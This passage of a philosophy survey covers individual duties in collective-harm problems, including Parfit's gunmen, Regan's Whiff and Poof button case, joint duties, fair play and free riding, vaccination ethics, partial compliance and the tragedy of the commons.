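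In another of her cases, two villains are opening the locks on a canal to drown a man who can't swim. A rescuer who slips into the water raises its level, but by too little to make things worse for him. On Wieland and van Oeveren's view, the rescuer thereby takes part in the attempt to drown him.

Nefsky concludes that adding to a quantity matters only if it could contribute towards the outcome. Wieland and van Oeveren's original principle seems plausible for the water cart, she suggests, because people already half believe that a pint would help. The cases are convincing against that principle, but they don't show that participation never matters unless it is useful. Nefsky herself treats inevitable harms, such as the weapons research in George's case, as a separate question. She even shares the feeling that the last of Parfit's Harmless Torturers has some reason not to turn up the current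 when the full harm is already inevitable.

Nefsky's argument leaves room for participation to matter to an actor who is certain that enough others will go ahead, because that actor faces the separate question about inevitable harms. In a 2022 revision of the view, Wieland holds that the reason to stay out of a harmful group gets stronger as it becomes more certain that the group will do the harm, so it is strongest for this actor. Nefsky thinks this is backwards for avoidable harms, because it implies that people would have the most reason to stop driving once the climate was beyond saving. But she allows that it may be a reasonable answer for inevitable harms.

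Under Wieland's revision, joining a beneficial group gives the same actor no reason to hold back, because there will be no such group to join. Under Kutz's test, the actor might not be complicit at all. A miller who pumps at high water to dry his own fields is not trying to do his part in bursting the dyke, so on this test alone he does not take part in the flood.

### How essential the harm is

Appeals to complicity can also rule out too much. Kutz's slogan is "no participation without implication", but Budolfson points out that almost everything in a shop depends on fuel from oil companies, which routinely commit serious abuses. If any connection with wrongdoing gave people a strong reason not to buy something, they would have a strong reason to avoid almost every product.

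Budolfson proposes instead that the reason not to do something is stronger the more essential the harm is to the act. The test is how different the world would have to be for the same act to succeed without the harm. Producing a can of vegetables may involve a surprising amount of harm from fertilisers and fuel. But a simple change in regulations could remove most of this harm without changing the vegetables, so the reason not to buy them is weak.

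Budolfson contrasts two creams for a skin condition. The makers of one kill innocent people and extract its main ingredient from their bodies, and one death is enough for about 100,000 bottles. The makers of the other harm nobody directly, but abuses by their suppliers and by oil companies bring the total harm per bottle to the same level. One patient's purchase changes nothing in either case. Budolfson expects most people to agree that a patient who needs one of the creams should choose the second. The killings are essential to making the first cream, while the second could be made in the same way without the abuses.

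The account also allows a reason to weaken over time. Budolfson supposes that in 1942 researchers could gain certain medical knowledge only through the kind of experiments the Nazis carried out on people. At that time, there was a strong reason not to use the knowledge. Researchers could now get it by other means, so the crimes are no longer essential to using it, and the reason has largely gone.

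An actor can have this reason even when certain that nobody else will hold back, because it does not depend on making a difference. In many cases of shared safety, however, it will be weak. The miller's pumping contributes to a flood only because too many other mills are running. If they stopped, he could drain his fields the same way without danger, so the harm is not very essential to what he does. By contrast, a chemical weapon works only if it can injure people, so harm is closely tied to the success of George's research, and his reason to refuse remains strong even if a keen rival is waiting to do the work.

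Budolfson gives no exact measure of how far the world would have to change. He says the weights should reflect our considered judgements about particular cases, which makes the account less useful when those judgements conflict. Suppose farmers can raise chickens humanely, but only at twice the price. Cruelty is then inessential to buying a chicken but much more essential to buying one at the present price, and a shopper who pays that price is doing both.

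## Duties derived from what the group ought to do

A miller at a full outlet can ask what all the millers together ought to do, and then work out his own part. If the best thing they could do is to stop their mills until the water falls, his part is to stop his. This approach is useful because asking what his own mill does to the flood may not tell him what he ought to do.

Parfit defended a principle of this kind in *Reasons and Persons*. He argued that an act that harms nobody can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, and that someone may have a duty to do something that benefits nobody on its own because it belongs to a set of acts that together benefit people. In his example, two gunmen shoot him at the same moment, and either shot would have killed him. Neither gunman makes him worse off, given what the other does, but together they do.

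The principle needs a limit on who belongs to the group. If the two gunmen and a stranger asleep in another country had all acted differently, Parfit would have lived, yet the stranger harmed nobody. Parfit therefore counted only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently, here the two gunmen. The definition works less well for Robinson on his flooded island, because any twelve of the fifty-one shovellers could have saved him by holding back. About 159 billion groups fit the definition, and nothing distinguishes one of them as the group that killed him. Parfit could say that each shoveller acts wrongly by belonging to at least one such group, but this adds little to the fact that each tipped in a load.

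An actor's reasons also depend on what she expects the others to do. On this view, someone with a pint of water has a reason to pour it into the cart only if she has reason to believe that the contributors will together help the thirsty men. So the principle gives nobody a reason to contribute alone when one pint would do no good. She also has no reason to contribute if the cart is already full.

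In *What We Together Do*, an unfinished draft, Parfit (1988) withdrew the principle, along with his earlier claim that it is a mistake to ignore what groups together do. In his terms, an act is *objectively* right if it is what the actor ought to do given all the facts, and *subjectively* right if it is what the actor ought to do given what he has reason to believe. Blame depends on whether the act was subjectively right. If neither gunman knew about the other, each had every reason to think that he was shortening a life, so each acted wrongly in the subjective sense. If they had agreed to shoot together, each did wrong by agreeing, because his agreement made the killing more likely. For gunmen who make no agreement but are each certain that the other will shoot, Parfit suggested only that their motives might deserve blame.

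He also came to think that the appeal to groups depends on the appeal to single acts. To decide who belongs to a group, we often have to ask whose acts had any effect, and to decide how strong the reason to join is, we have to ask what joining would change. He still thought the appeal to groups might be useful in practice. A driver in Los Angeles with a faulty exhaust may find it easier to take the fumes seriously when thinking about what all such drivers together do to the city's air.

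### Whiff and Poof

Part of Parfit's draft replies to Regan (1980), who imagined two people, Whiff and Poof, in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*. Each can push a button or not, and neither can influence the other. The numbers give the overall value of each outcome, not the benefit to either person.

| | Poof pushes | Poof does not push |
|---|---|---|
| **Whiff pushes** | 10 | 0 |
| **Whiff does not push** | 0 | 6 |

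Two farmers might face such a choice if they could either repair an old dyke or build a better one behind it, and neither dyke would hold unless both farmers worked on it.

If neither Whiff nor Poof pushes, the value is 6. Each has done the best he could given what the other did, because pushing alone would have reduced the value to 0. Both therefore satisfy act utilitarianism, which requires each person to do whatever has the best consequences in the circumstances, even though they could have achieved 10 by pushing together. Pushing together would also have satisfied the theory, so it allows the best outcome but does not guarantee it.

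This case has the structure of the assurance game, except that Whiff and Poof want exactly the same thing, while the players in that game looked after their own payoffs. A little concern for others was enough to get two mill owners out of the prisoner's dilemma, but even perfect concern for others does not solve the problem here.

It may seem obvious that Whiff and Poof should both push their buttons. Discussing a similar case, the philosopher J. L. Mackie argued that rational people of goodwill who understood one another would choose the best combination. Regan agrees that both should push, but denies that act utilitarianism explains why. If Poof for some reason doesn't push, the theory requires Whiff not to push either.

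Parfit replied that the case is hard only for theorists. In practice, each person has to act on a prediction. If *p* is the probability that Poof will push, the expected value is 10*p* for pushing and 6(1 − *p*) for not pushing, so Whiff should push if *p* is above 3/8. Even a probability of 1/2 would be enough, and Whiff can usually expect a higher one, because 10 is the obvious result for both to aim at. Both might still fail to push if a practical joker had persuaded each that the other would not, but then Parfit would blame the joker. He thought one added sentence would repair the objective standard, namely that when neither pushes, each acts rightly but they together act wrongly, much as people who are each weak can together be strong.

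His practical reply is less reassuring for larger groups. Suppose ten people must all push to reach a value of 10, and that otherwise the value is 6, less 1 for every wasted push. If the other nine push, the tenth person gains 13 units by pushing too, because the value is 10 rather than −3. In every other case, one more push loses a unit. If each of the nine independently has an even chance of pushing, the chance that all nine push is 1 in 512, so it isn't worthwhile for the tenth to push. It becomes worthwhile only when each of the others is at least about 75% likely to push. Ten careful people who were less confident than that would all hold off, and each would be right to do so on the evidence.

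### What if everyone did that?

An older way to derive one person's duty from everyone's conduct is to imagine that everyone acts alike. Immanuel Kant held that people should act only on principles they could will everyone to follow. According to the generalisation argument, an act is wrong when the results would be bad if everyone did it. According to rule consequentialism, people should follow the rules whose general acceptance would have the best results. A miller who pumps at high water seems to fail all three tests, whether or not his mill alone makes a difference, because the dyke would burst if every miller did the same.

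But other people may not follow the ideal rule. In Regan's case, the best pattern is for both to push. If Whiff pushes and Poof does not, the value of the outcome falls from 6 to 0. Following the rule when others do not does harm here, as it might for Glover's state that disarms while its neighbours stay armed. At the outlet it may only be useless, since a miller who stops pumping while hundreds continue gets wet fields and the dyke bursts anyway.

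Making the duty conditional, so that each person must push if the other does and not otherwise, does not solve the problem. If neither pushes, both have followed the rule, and the outcome is again 6.

Regan found a further difficulty in theories that let people follow any set of rules that would produce the best result if everyone obeyed it. One such set requires Whiff and Poof both to push, whatever happens. Another requires Poof to push whatever happens, and Whiff to push only if Poof does. Either set produces 10 if both people obey it, so both sets pass the test. But if Poof does not push, the first set requires Whiff to push and the second forbids it. Because the test assumes that everyone obeys, it gives Whiff no basis for choosing between them.

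Sometimes the best result requires people in the same position to do different things. In another of Regan's examples, the value is 4 if exactly one of two people pushes, 3 if both do and 0 if neither does. If each asks "what if everyone did that?", both will push, because 3 is better than 0, and the result will be 3 instead of 4.

The result of a universalising test can also depend on how one states the principle. Fanciullo, in *The Psychological Basis of Collective Action*, points out that a donor at the water cart might act on the principle "don't contribute when it would make no difference". Everyone could adopt that principle without contradiction. A Kantian might answer that nobody who wants the men to have water could will that everyone reason this way. This reply is fair but leaves open what the donor should do if the others reason this way.

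Parfit granted that ignoring evidence about what others will do sometimes leads to a better outcome. Two rule consequentialists who disregarded the joker and followed the best rule would reach 10. But he thought that people who habitually disregarded such evidence would lose more often than they gained.

### Cooperating with whoever is willing

Regan wanted a theory whose followers, however many there are, would produce the best result they could together have produced, given how everyone else behaves. He called this property *adaptability* and argued that no theory of the form "do the act that …" can have it. An adaptable theory must also specify how people should approach the decision, not just which act to perform.

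His own proposal, *cooperative utilitarianism*, asks each person to take five steps:

1. Be ready to take part in a joint effort to produce the best result.
2. Find out who else is ready and understands the situation.
3. Find out how everyone else will behave, or how they would respond.
4. Work out the best plan for those who are ready, given the behaviour of the rest.
5. Do one's own part in that plan.

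If Whiff and Poof both follow these steps correctly, they recognise each other as willing to cooperate, and both push. If Poof is unwilling, Whiff has nobody to cooperate with and does best by not pushing. The procedure therefore avoids the problem with ideal rules. It also explains what went wrong when two people who could have cooperated end up with 6: at least one of them failed at some step.

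Suppose an outlet serves a hundred mills and will be safe if thirty of them stop. If forty owners are willing, the best plan is for thirty to stop while the other ten keep draining their fields. If only twenty are willing and stopping twenty mills would achieve nothing, the best plan is for nobody to stop. Cooperative utilitarianism therefore never requires restraint that is both burdensome and certain to be useless, but it does require every owner to be ready to stop. Regan quotes the philosopher Colin Strang on a volunteer who arrives to launch a lifeboat that needs two people. If nobody joins him, he can only wait, and he has done what morality requires.

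The second step is the difficult one, because Poof counts as willing and able to cooperate only if he correctly identifies the other cooperators, who include Whiff only if Whiff correctly identifies Poof, and so on. Regan devised a detailed procedure to show that this need not be circular or endless. Parfit was unconvinced. He called the theory extremely complicated and noted that, as Regan admitted, it cannot fully explain how people manage to cooperate.

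Whether such a theory is needed depends on which failures count against simpler theories. Chappell holds that harm counts against a theory only when it is done by people who successfully follow that theory. On this view, Poof's refusal to cooperate is Poof's fault and doesn't count against a theory on which Whiff should accept 6. But when both follow act utilitarianism and still end up with 6, the objection is fair, at least against the objective version.

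Chappell uses the same standard against arguments from buffers. Suppliers might not react until 300 customers change their habits. If only 100 would change even when morality required it, those 100 are powerless both individually and as a group, so excusing each of them creates no conflict. If 400 would, no customer can be confident that the buffer will absorb one more change. This is a good reply where people have a fair idea of how willing the others are to change. But a misleading poll could convince each of the 400 that the others would never change, so that none of them does. Each is then right that changing alone would achieve nothing, and they fail as a group much as Whiff and Poof do.

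Fred Feldman gave the name "principle of moral harmony" to the idea that people who all act rightly will produce the best result open to them. In *Doing Wrong with Others*, Baum (2025) asks how far consequentialists can keep this principle. He begins with the German government's appeal to households to save gas after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, to which critics objected that private savings were tiny beside industrial demand. Baum uses game theory to extend consequentialism to decisions that several people face together, and calls the result *multi-agent consequentialism*. He argues that it satisfies the principle in a broad class of cases. In another important class, he thinks people who all act rightly may still miss the best result, but he does not think this is a reason to give up consequentialism.

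### A duty to be willing

Fanciullo also looks for the fault in people's attitudes, building on the suggestion that a donor's reason to contribute depends on the others' willingness to do so. If the others meant to give nothing but might well accidentally spill their pints into the cart, a donor would seem to have less reason to add hers, even if the men were just as likely to get enough water.

He proposes that each donor has a duty to form a conditional intention: to contribute if and only if enough particular other people have the same intention. The argument runs as follows:

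1. A donor should want the men's relief more than she wants to keep her water, if her wish to keep it is weak.
2. She should therefore prefer a situation in which her pint settles whether they get relief to one in which it makes no difference.
3. Her pint can settle this only if she forms the conditional intention.
4. So she should form it.

Suppose 9,000 donors all form this intention about one another, and each knows that the others have. They all pour in their water. If any one of them had lacked the intention, the condition would have failed for the rest, and they would have kept their water. Each pint therefore makes a difference, so the premise that a single act changes nothing stopped being true once the donors became willing to cooperate.

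But the donors gain this influence by making the relief more fragile. If 9,500 of them depend on one another in this way and one drops out, the other 9,499 also withhold their water, even if 9,000 pints would have been enough. Nobody who cared about the men would want that. Fanciullo reduces the problem by saying that the duty lapses for anyone who reasonably believes the men will get enough water anyway. It would be safer for the men if each donor intended to give as long as enough others did, whoever they were, but then each pint would no longer be guaranteed to matter.

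If the donors are cut off from one another, Fanciullo thinks none of them is especially blameworthy for keeping their water. In ordinary life, people can communicate but cannot see one another's intentions, so they may also have to announce their own willingness, encourage others, or criticise those who refuse. Fanciullo presents the conditional intention as only the start of a solution.

### From "we ought" to "I ought"

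Regan and Fanciullo both end with requirements on individuals, but other philosophers think that some duties belong to several people at once. In *The Possibility of Collective Moral Obligations*, Schwenkenbecher describes ten passers-by who see a motorcyclist trapped under a burning car, which they can lift only together. Since none of them can free him alone, no single passer-by can have a duty to do so, yet it is hard to accept that nobody ought to. Schwenkenbecher concludes that they hold the duty jointly, as two people play a duet. Others, including Felix Pinkert, also speak of joint obligations in this sense.

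To work out her own part in the joint duty, a passer-by has to use what Schwenkenbecher calls *we-reasoning*. She starts with the best thing the group could do, which is to lift the car, and then asks what her part would be. It might be to take hold of the bumper, or to shout for the others to come. If she considers only her own options, she will decide to help lift if enough others do, and otherwise to phone for an ambulance, and ten people who reason like this may all stand waiting.

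Members of a group can have different parts in a joint duty. If three people stand by a heavy table that only two can lift at once, they cannot each have a duty to lift it. Schwenkenbecher holds that all three have a joint duty to ensure that two of them lift and the third keeps out of the way. In such cases, asking "what if everyone did that?" is a poor way to decide what to do.

A joint duty also requires *joint ability*. The people must have some combination of acts open to them that would produce the result, and they must be able to perform those acts as parts of a combined effort. Schwenkenbecher holds that people during the industrial revolution could not jointly have prevented global warming, because they did not know that burning fossil fuels caused it. Information can create joint ability even among people who never meet, as when a council asks the owners on both shores of a lake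 to keep sewage out of the water and tells each shore that it has asked the other.

Björnsson, in *On individual and shared obligations*, explains shared obligations by what people ought to care about. On his account, a group has an obligation to do something if it matters morally and the group would reliably do it if all the members cared as much as they morally ought to. Suppose some teenagers have chased a cat up a tree, and it takes two of them to put up a ladder. They share an obligation to get the cat down, because they would do so if they all cared enough. If only one of them is willing to help, she cannot put up the ladder, so she has no obligation of her own to rescue the cat, although she still shares one with the others.

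Björnsson also doesn't think that joining in always has value of its own. He imagines two people struggling to save a drowning man, while a bystander on the shore is too weak to improve their chances. Nearby, a second swimmer has almost reached land by himself. Making the last stretch even slightly easier for the second swimmer seems a better use of the bystander's effort than joining the rescue without improving its chances. Björnsson suggests that people feel drawn to join in because visible contributions to a good cause usually have a fair chance of helping. The feeling is a sensible guide to which options to consider, but better information can override it.

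Stephanie Collins and Holly Lawford-Smith doubt that an unorganised crowd can have duties. Ten strangers on a pavement lack the procedures for forming plans and responding to reasons that a state or a company may have. On this view, only the individual passers-by have duties, which are to take steps towards forming a group that can act. It follows that nobody had a duty to free the motorcyclist, and Lawford-Smith accepts this.

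Björnsson replies that a crowd can share a duty without being an agent, so long as its members are agents. Lawford-Smith also questions whether people who act separately have enough control over the result to have a duty to produce it. But a group of teenagers can let an elderly neighbour sleep if each of them keeps quiet, even if none knows of the others' efforts, just as one teenager keeps quiet all night through many separate acts of restraint. The comparison is convincing for noise, where nobody needs to know what the others are doing, but less so for the car, which the strangers cannot lift until they start to coordinate.

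Fanciullo raises a different objection. If no donor has a duty to add a pint, it is unclear where the group's duty to relieve the men comes from. Schwenkenbecher and Björnsson can answer that the donors together can do what none of them can do alone. Fanciullo also argues that even if the group has a duty, a donor whose pint would change nothing can still ask why she may not keep it. This is harder to answer, because although we-reasoning gives her a part in the best plan, that part may no longer serve any purpose if the others have plainly abandoned the plan.

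Schwenkenbecher accepts that people may lack grounds for we-reasoning when nobody else seems willing to contribute. But if enough is at stake, she thinks a conscientious person must first try to persuade them. In practice, her view is close to Collins and Lawford-Smith's. On both views, the passer-by who finds nine people staring at the burning car should start by calling them over, whether or not the ten already share a duty to lift it.

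## Fair shares, free riding and partial compliance

A miller who knows that all the other mills have stopped for high water can safely run his own. The dyke will hold, his fields will drain, and his neighbours will lose nothing. They would still resent him, and the *principle of fair play* is an attempt to explain why their resentment would be justified.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart stated the principle in 1955. People who restrict their liberty under the rules of a joint enterprise, he wrote, have a right to "a similar submission from those who have benefited by their submission" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). John Rawls's version, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), applies only if the institution is just and the person has voluntarily accepted its benefits or used the opportunities it offers.

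The standard case in Cullity's *Moral Free Riding* (1995) is a passenger who rides without a ticket on buses that rely on people's honesty. One unpaid fare harms nobody, but she acts unfairly by allowing herself a free ride that is available only because other passengers don't take one. The miller who pumps while the others wait does the same, so he has a reason to stop that doesn't depend on what his mill does to the dyke.

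### Benefits nobody asked for

Robert Nozick objected that people cannot put others in their debt by pressing benefits on them. In his best-known example, reproduced in the Mises Institute's *Nozick on Our Debt to Society*, your neighbours find a public address system and draw up a rota for running it. Each of the 364 other adults has a day for playing records, reading news and telling stories. Your turn comes after 138 days. You have enjoyed some of the broadcasts, but Nozick denies that you owe the neighbourhood a day.

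Rawls's condition of voluntary acceptance avoids this result but creates a serious problem where safety is concerned. A farmer who lives behind a dyke cannot decline its protection. If only benefits that people choose to take can create duties, the principle of fair play applies to the bus passenger but not to most of the collective goods that make individual duty hard to explain.

Cullity therefore drops the condition and looks for another way to rule out unreasonable demands. He contrasts two cases. In one, elves repair the shoes a householder has left outside overnight, then send a bill. In the other, pollution from fishing boats is damaging the catch on a lake, and all but one of the fishermen agree to stop polluting and help clean the water. The one who refuses protests that he never asked for cleaner water and is only doing what he has always done. His pollution alone may not affect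 the fish. Cullity thinks the householder may refuse to pay but the fisherman is being unfair.

Cullity distinguishes the cases by what would follow if people had to honour every similar demand. If people had to pay the elves, they would also have to pay for any other unrequested service worth its price, and nearly everyone would be worse off. Hardly anyone would be worse off if people had to honour the fishermen's demand and others like it, which ask for a fair sacrifice to protect everyone's livelihood. Cullity adds that the person must still gain on balance after doing their part, and must not be refusing because of a legitimate moral objection to the scheme.

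Both the bus passenger and the fisherman depend on other people's willingness to pay without sharing it. An opponent may object that the passenger takes a benefit while the fisherman merely receives one, but Cullity asks what the taking contributes to the unfairness. Passengers who pay also take the ride, so taking it is not wrong in itself. Nor does the unfairness require a plan to travel free, because a passenger might board meaning to pay, find no conductor and decide to keep quiet. An opponent who insists that taking still matters has to explain why, when the dependence is the same.

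Klosko, in *Fairness Obligations and Non-acceptance of Benefits*, instead bases the obligation on how important the benefit is. He argues that people can owe a contribution towards goods they never sought if the goods are worth the effort, the scheme distributes benefits and burdens fairly, and the goods are "presumptively beneficial", meaning we may assume anyone needs them for an acceptable life. National defence is his main example.

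Someone might say that they don't want to be defended. Klosko replies that they give up nothing by saying so, because they will be defended anyway. He gives the example of a patient who wants a kidney transplant but refuses it to avoid owing anything to the organ-sharing scheme, knowing that the doctors will sedate her and operate regardless. Her refusal is insincere, and she still owes her part. Klosko therefore asks people who reject such a good to explain how they would cope without it. A committed pacifist who would accept the dangers of having no army might pass this test, but a farmer on low ground who claims not to want the dyke probably would not.

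Klosko's reply works well for dykes and armies, but less well for a small reduction in a risk that is already low, since people can live acceptable lives without that reduction. Cullity's conditions are easier to meet in such a case, because the person need only gain more than they give up.

### Why fair play does not tell anyone to go first

Hart's right belongs to people who have already submitted to a restriction. Before any miller has stopped his mill, nobody has made a sacrifice for the rest to match. Cullity accepts this limit. Nefsky's *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm* quotes a later essay in which Cullity says that nobody is "arrogating any special privileges in refusing to get it started". Fair play thus explains a duty to comply much better than a duty to go first.

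A scheme that only a few people follow may also fail to create the duty. If twenty of a hundred mills stop and the dyke bursts anyway, the twenty owners have wet fields, but the other eighty have gained nothing from their restraint. Even a scheme that produces a benefit may require too much. Cullity imagines a substance that fish need in moderate amounts but that poisons them in large ones. Several fishermen give it up and the fish recover, although the fish would all have died if everyone had given it up. A fisherman who still uses a little can fairly say that he owes more to those who broke the scheme's rule than to those who followed it.

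Fair play also applies only to people who share in the benefit. The donors at Parfit's water cart are not thirsty, so one who keeps a pint is not free riding on the others. Any unfairness would have to come from leaving the others to carry out a collective duty to relieve the men. The most developed fairness argument for getting vaccinated relies on the same idea.

### The duty to get vaccinated

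Giubilini, Douglas and Savulescu (2018), in *The moral obligation to be vaccinated*, start from the duty of easy rescue. Someone who passes a child drowning in a shallow pond ought to pull the child out, even at the price of muddy clothes. Their argument applies the same thought to a whole community:

1. A group ought to prevent serious harm when it can do so at a small cost to each member.
2. A community can achieve herd immunity at a small cost to each member.
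3. So the community ought to achieve it.
4. Fairness requires the members to share the burdens of a duty that they have together.
5. So each member ought to get vaccinated, unless the vaccine would be a heavy burden for that person.

The exception in step 5 covers people for whom vaccination is unsafe because of allergies or a weakened immune system. If someone's religious or moral distress is severe enough to excuse them too, Giubilini and colleagues think that person should contribute to public health in some other way.

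Giubilini and colleagues hold that people can fail to do their share of what the community ought to achieve without free riding. Suppose a community has herd immunity against measles but not against HPV, a virus that can cause cancer. A person who refuses the measles vaccine free rides on the others, while one who refuses the HPV vaccine does not, because there is no herd immunity to benefit from. On their view, both fail to do their share. *Demandingness and Public Health Ethics* extends the idea of a fair contribution to patients who forgo antibiotics, although one patient's restraint makes no significant difference to the spread of resistance.

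How much an obligation to get vaccinated must rest on fairness depends on how much one more vaccination would protect other people. In the earlier example of a town of 10,000, an R0 of 4 puts the herd-immunity threshold at 75%. The table gives estimates from a standard epidemic model, assuming a perfect vaccine and random mixing.

| Residents already immune | Infections that one more vaccination prevents in other people |
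|---|---|
| **30%** | About 0.25 in each outbreak that takes hold |
| **70%** | About 1.5 in each outbreak that takes hold |
| **95%** | About 1 in 8,000 for each infected visitor |

At 95%, the town is well above the threshold, and one person's refusal has a tiny effect on others. Giubilini and colleagues answer with a comparison to tax. A state could manage without a few people's taxes, and those people would be better off, but nobody thinks this entitles them not to pay. The person who refuses can also be accused of free riding, since they enjoy protection that others produced.

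Fairness alone does not require every resident to be vaccinated. If a town of 10,000 needs only 7,500 immune residents, it could exempt those for whom the vaccine is unsafe and distribute the remaining exemptions by lottery, which would treat everyone fairly. But fairness does count against a healthy resident who claims an exemption without giving the many others who might want one the same chance.

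When only 30% of people are vaccinated, there is no herd immunity. The philosopher Mark Navin concludes that people then have no duty of fairness to contribute to it, because such a duty exists only if most other people act on it. Giubilini and colleagues reply that people should still get vaccinated out of concern for others' welfare. They claim that anyone who refuses the vaccine significantly increases the risk to others, especially where few people have had it.

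The table suggests otherwise, because one more vaccination protects others much less at 30% coverage than at 70%. At 30%, an outbreak reaches more than nine in ten of those who are not immune, so most of the people one resident might have infected would catch the disease from somebody else, as in other cases of pre-emption. With an R0 of 12, closer to that of measles, one more vaccination at 30% prevents only about a 500th of an infection in other people. Vaccination still protects the recipient and might protect a vulnerable relative who meets few other people, but the wider benefit that is supposed to replace fairness may be small.

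Giubilini and colleagues also suggest that fairness might still apply, just as someone might owe their own taxes, and no more, even if most people evaded theirs. But they concede that this duty would be weak, that it would weaken further as more people defaulted, and that many would not recognise it.

### A fair share of what?

In the town with 95% coverage, where one more vaccination does least for other people, the argument for getting vaccinated rests mostly on fairness. Nefsky argues that fairness is not enough by itself, because an act that does nothing towards a goal is not a share of the work.

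Nefsky begins with Glover's objection to the idea that not voting is unfair to those who vote. Suppose eight people need to push a car up a hill, though six could manage it. If two sit and watch, the others have to push harder, which is unfair. But nobody has to vote harder because someone else stayed at home, so Glover sees no injustice in staying at home. Nefsky thinks this doesn't answer anyone who believes that leaving the work to others is unfair in itself. Her own objection is that people can leave work to others only if they could have done some of it themselves.

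She adds an adult called Small to the group, who has the muscles of a two-year-old. If he pushes as hard as he can, the car goes no faster and the others find pushing no easier. It would be odd to tell him that fairness requires him to push, although it might require him to do something useful, such as steering. If a pint of water does no more for the thirsty men than Small's pushing does for the car, pouring it into the cart is not doing a fair share to relieve them.

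A reason to equalise burdens is not by itself a reason to take the step that protects people. It may be unfair to keep a pint of water when others have given theirs away, whatever the pint would achieve. But Nefsky points out that the person keeping it could remove this inequality just as well by pouring the water on the ground. Similarly, a resident who had an injection of salt water would bear much the same burden as the neighbours without making anyone safer.

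Small is an exception in a group of people who can push, whereas the donors are all alike. Nefsky agrees that if thousands of people with Small's condition could move the car together, each would have a reason to push, and pushing might well be a fair share. But she thinks this is because each push would help, and a theory still has to explain in what sense it would. In her 2023 paper, Nefsky likewise says that other moral considerations can build on such an explanation once there is one.

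The objection is convincing for acts that are entirely useless, but fairness still matters in many other cases. An effect can be too small to justify a sacrifice by itself and still be enough to make the act part of the shared effort. One vaccination at 95% coverage makes the town very slightly safer, and fairness can then explain why the resident should not leave it to others. Where an extra contribution adds nothing, people can often rearrange the work. If idling thirty mills is enough and forty owners are willing, the owners can take turns, so that each does something useful.

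### When four out of ten default

So far the question has been whether someone must do their own share. *Partial Compliance Theory*, by Kugelberg and Stemplowska, surveys a field that also covers what people owe when others fail to do theirs. Suppose ten actors each owe 10 units of work towards a flood defence that needs 100. Four could do their part but do nothing. If the other six do only their original shares, the total is 60. To make up the missing 40, each of the six has to do about 6.7 more units.

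| Number who default | Total if the rest do 10 each | Work per remaining actor to reach 100 |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 100 | 10 |
| **4** | 60 | 16.7 |
| **8** | 20 | 50 |
| **9** | 10 | 100 |

Liam Murphy holds that nobody has to do more than they would have to if everyone complied, so each of the six owes 10 units however many others default. He argues that it would be unfair to make them do more because other people have failed to do their share. But the people the flood defence protects have not failed anyone either. The paper *fair shares and others responsibilities* (2008) objects that they should not have to suffer because others default, and that their suffering would be much more serious than an extra burden on the six.

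Some philosophers reply to Murphy that what an actor owes to the people in danger is separate from how fairly the actors treat one another. Suppose two strangers pass a pond where two children are drowning, and one stranger walks on. The other can complain, but few people would accept the complaint as a reason to save only one child.

*Slack Taking and Burden Dumping* (2023) argues that the six must take up the slack, and that the defaulters treat them unfairly as well as wronging the people they failed to help. The defaulters treat the six unfairly only if they are blameworthy for ignoring moral reasons to act and their failure leaves work that the others have to take on. If one of the four had been unable to work, that actor would not have treated anyone unfairly. Murphy's limit would then presumably rise to about 11.1 units, because full compliance would mean that nine actors shared the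 100.

In *Taking up the slack*, David Miller (2013) considers actors who can avert a harm together and can divide the responsibility fairly. He denies that a defaulter's responsibility passes to those who have already done their part, but this leaves room for a weaker obligation to do more. Stemplowska, in *Coercing Compliers to Do More Than One's Fair Share*, describes such a position in the debate about refugees, on which a state has no enforceable duty to exceed its fair share but still has a humanitarian obligation to do so. She instead defends the "responsive view", on which the duty to take up the slack can be enforceable under certain conditions. In the example, the two positions differ on whether anyone may compel the six to do 16.7 units each or may only ask them to.

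Murphy's limit is hard to accept as an absolute rule. If 6.7 extra units from each of the six would prevent many deaths, the unfairness of having to provide them seems a poor reason to refuse. The limit is more plausible in the last row of the table, where one actor would have to do the work of ten, but that is partly because the burden is so large, which would matter even if the other nine had a good excuse.

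How contributions combine also matters. If each unit of work prevents the same amount of damage, doing 60 units out of 100 still does 60% of the good. If the defence holds only at 100 units, six actors who do 10 each waste their effort, so they have to choose between doing much more and doing nothing. If a dyke protects only as well as its weakest stretch, adding extra earth to one's own stretch is useless, so taking up the slack means repairing somebody else's.

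When the precaution is a form of restraint, people who comply may be unable to make up directly for those who don't. Nobody can make up for a neighbour's refusal of a vaccine by having the same vaccine twice, and a miller who has already stopped his mill cannot offset four others that are still pumping. He can do more only by persuading their owners to stop, paying them to do so, or pressing for a rule that binds them.

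## Stopping alone or working for a common rule

A miller who has already stopped his own mill can still press for a rule that binds the others. Johnson (2003), in *Ethical Obligations in a Tragedy of the Commons*, argues that the miller always had a duty to press for the rule but never had a duty to stop alone. Johnson rejects the view, which he thinks most people hold, that everyone should cut their use of a shared resource to a level that would be sustainable if all did the same, whatever the others actually do. This view calls for *unilateral restraint*, which means holding back without assurance that others will do so too. Johnson thinks such restraint is usually permissible and perhaps even admirable.

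### The herders' arithmetic

Johnson uses Hardin's example of a pasture that several herders share without any agreement about how many animals each may keep. No single herd is large enough to damage the grass, but all the herds together are. If X is the total number of animals on the pasture, each herder can expect the following:

| | Gain to the herder | Loss to the herder |
|---|---|---|
| **Adds an animal** | 1 | 1/X |
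| **Removes an animal** | 1/X | 1 |

Suppose 100 animals graze a shared pasture. A herder who removes one of hers loses all of its meat and wool, worth 1, and gains only 0.01 from the better grass, because she shares that improvement with everyone else. If she adds an animal instead, she gains 1 and loses 0.01.

According to Johnson, ruin is inevitable if the herders act under these rules:

1. They care only about what they get from the pasture.
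2. They can communicate only by grazing more animals or fewer.
3. Each keeps the whole benefit of an extra animal and shares its cost, but bears the whole cost of removing one and shares the benefit.
4. Anyone can use the grass that someone else saves.

Under the fourth rule, if one herder holds back, another herder's sheep eat the grass she leaves. A few herders who are greedy or ignorant, or who doubt that everyone else will hold back, can undo the restraint of the others. The herders who held back then lose their living to those who didn't. Every herder can see this, so none can reasonably expect enough others to follow her example.

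Real communities often avoid overgrazing because the first two rules rarely hold. People have consciences and reputations, and they can talk. They can agree on limits, watch one another and penalise cheats, so each herder can expect her restraint to preserve some grass for her own animals. Johnson objects that people who rely on unilateral restraint act as if the second rule held, because they communicate with the other herders only by grazing one sheep fewer.

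His case against a duty of unilateral restraint runs as follows:

1. No single herder's use harms the pasture, so the only reason to hold back alone is to help prevent the collective harm.
2. Holding back alone has no reasonable prospect of helping to prevent it.
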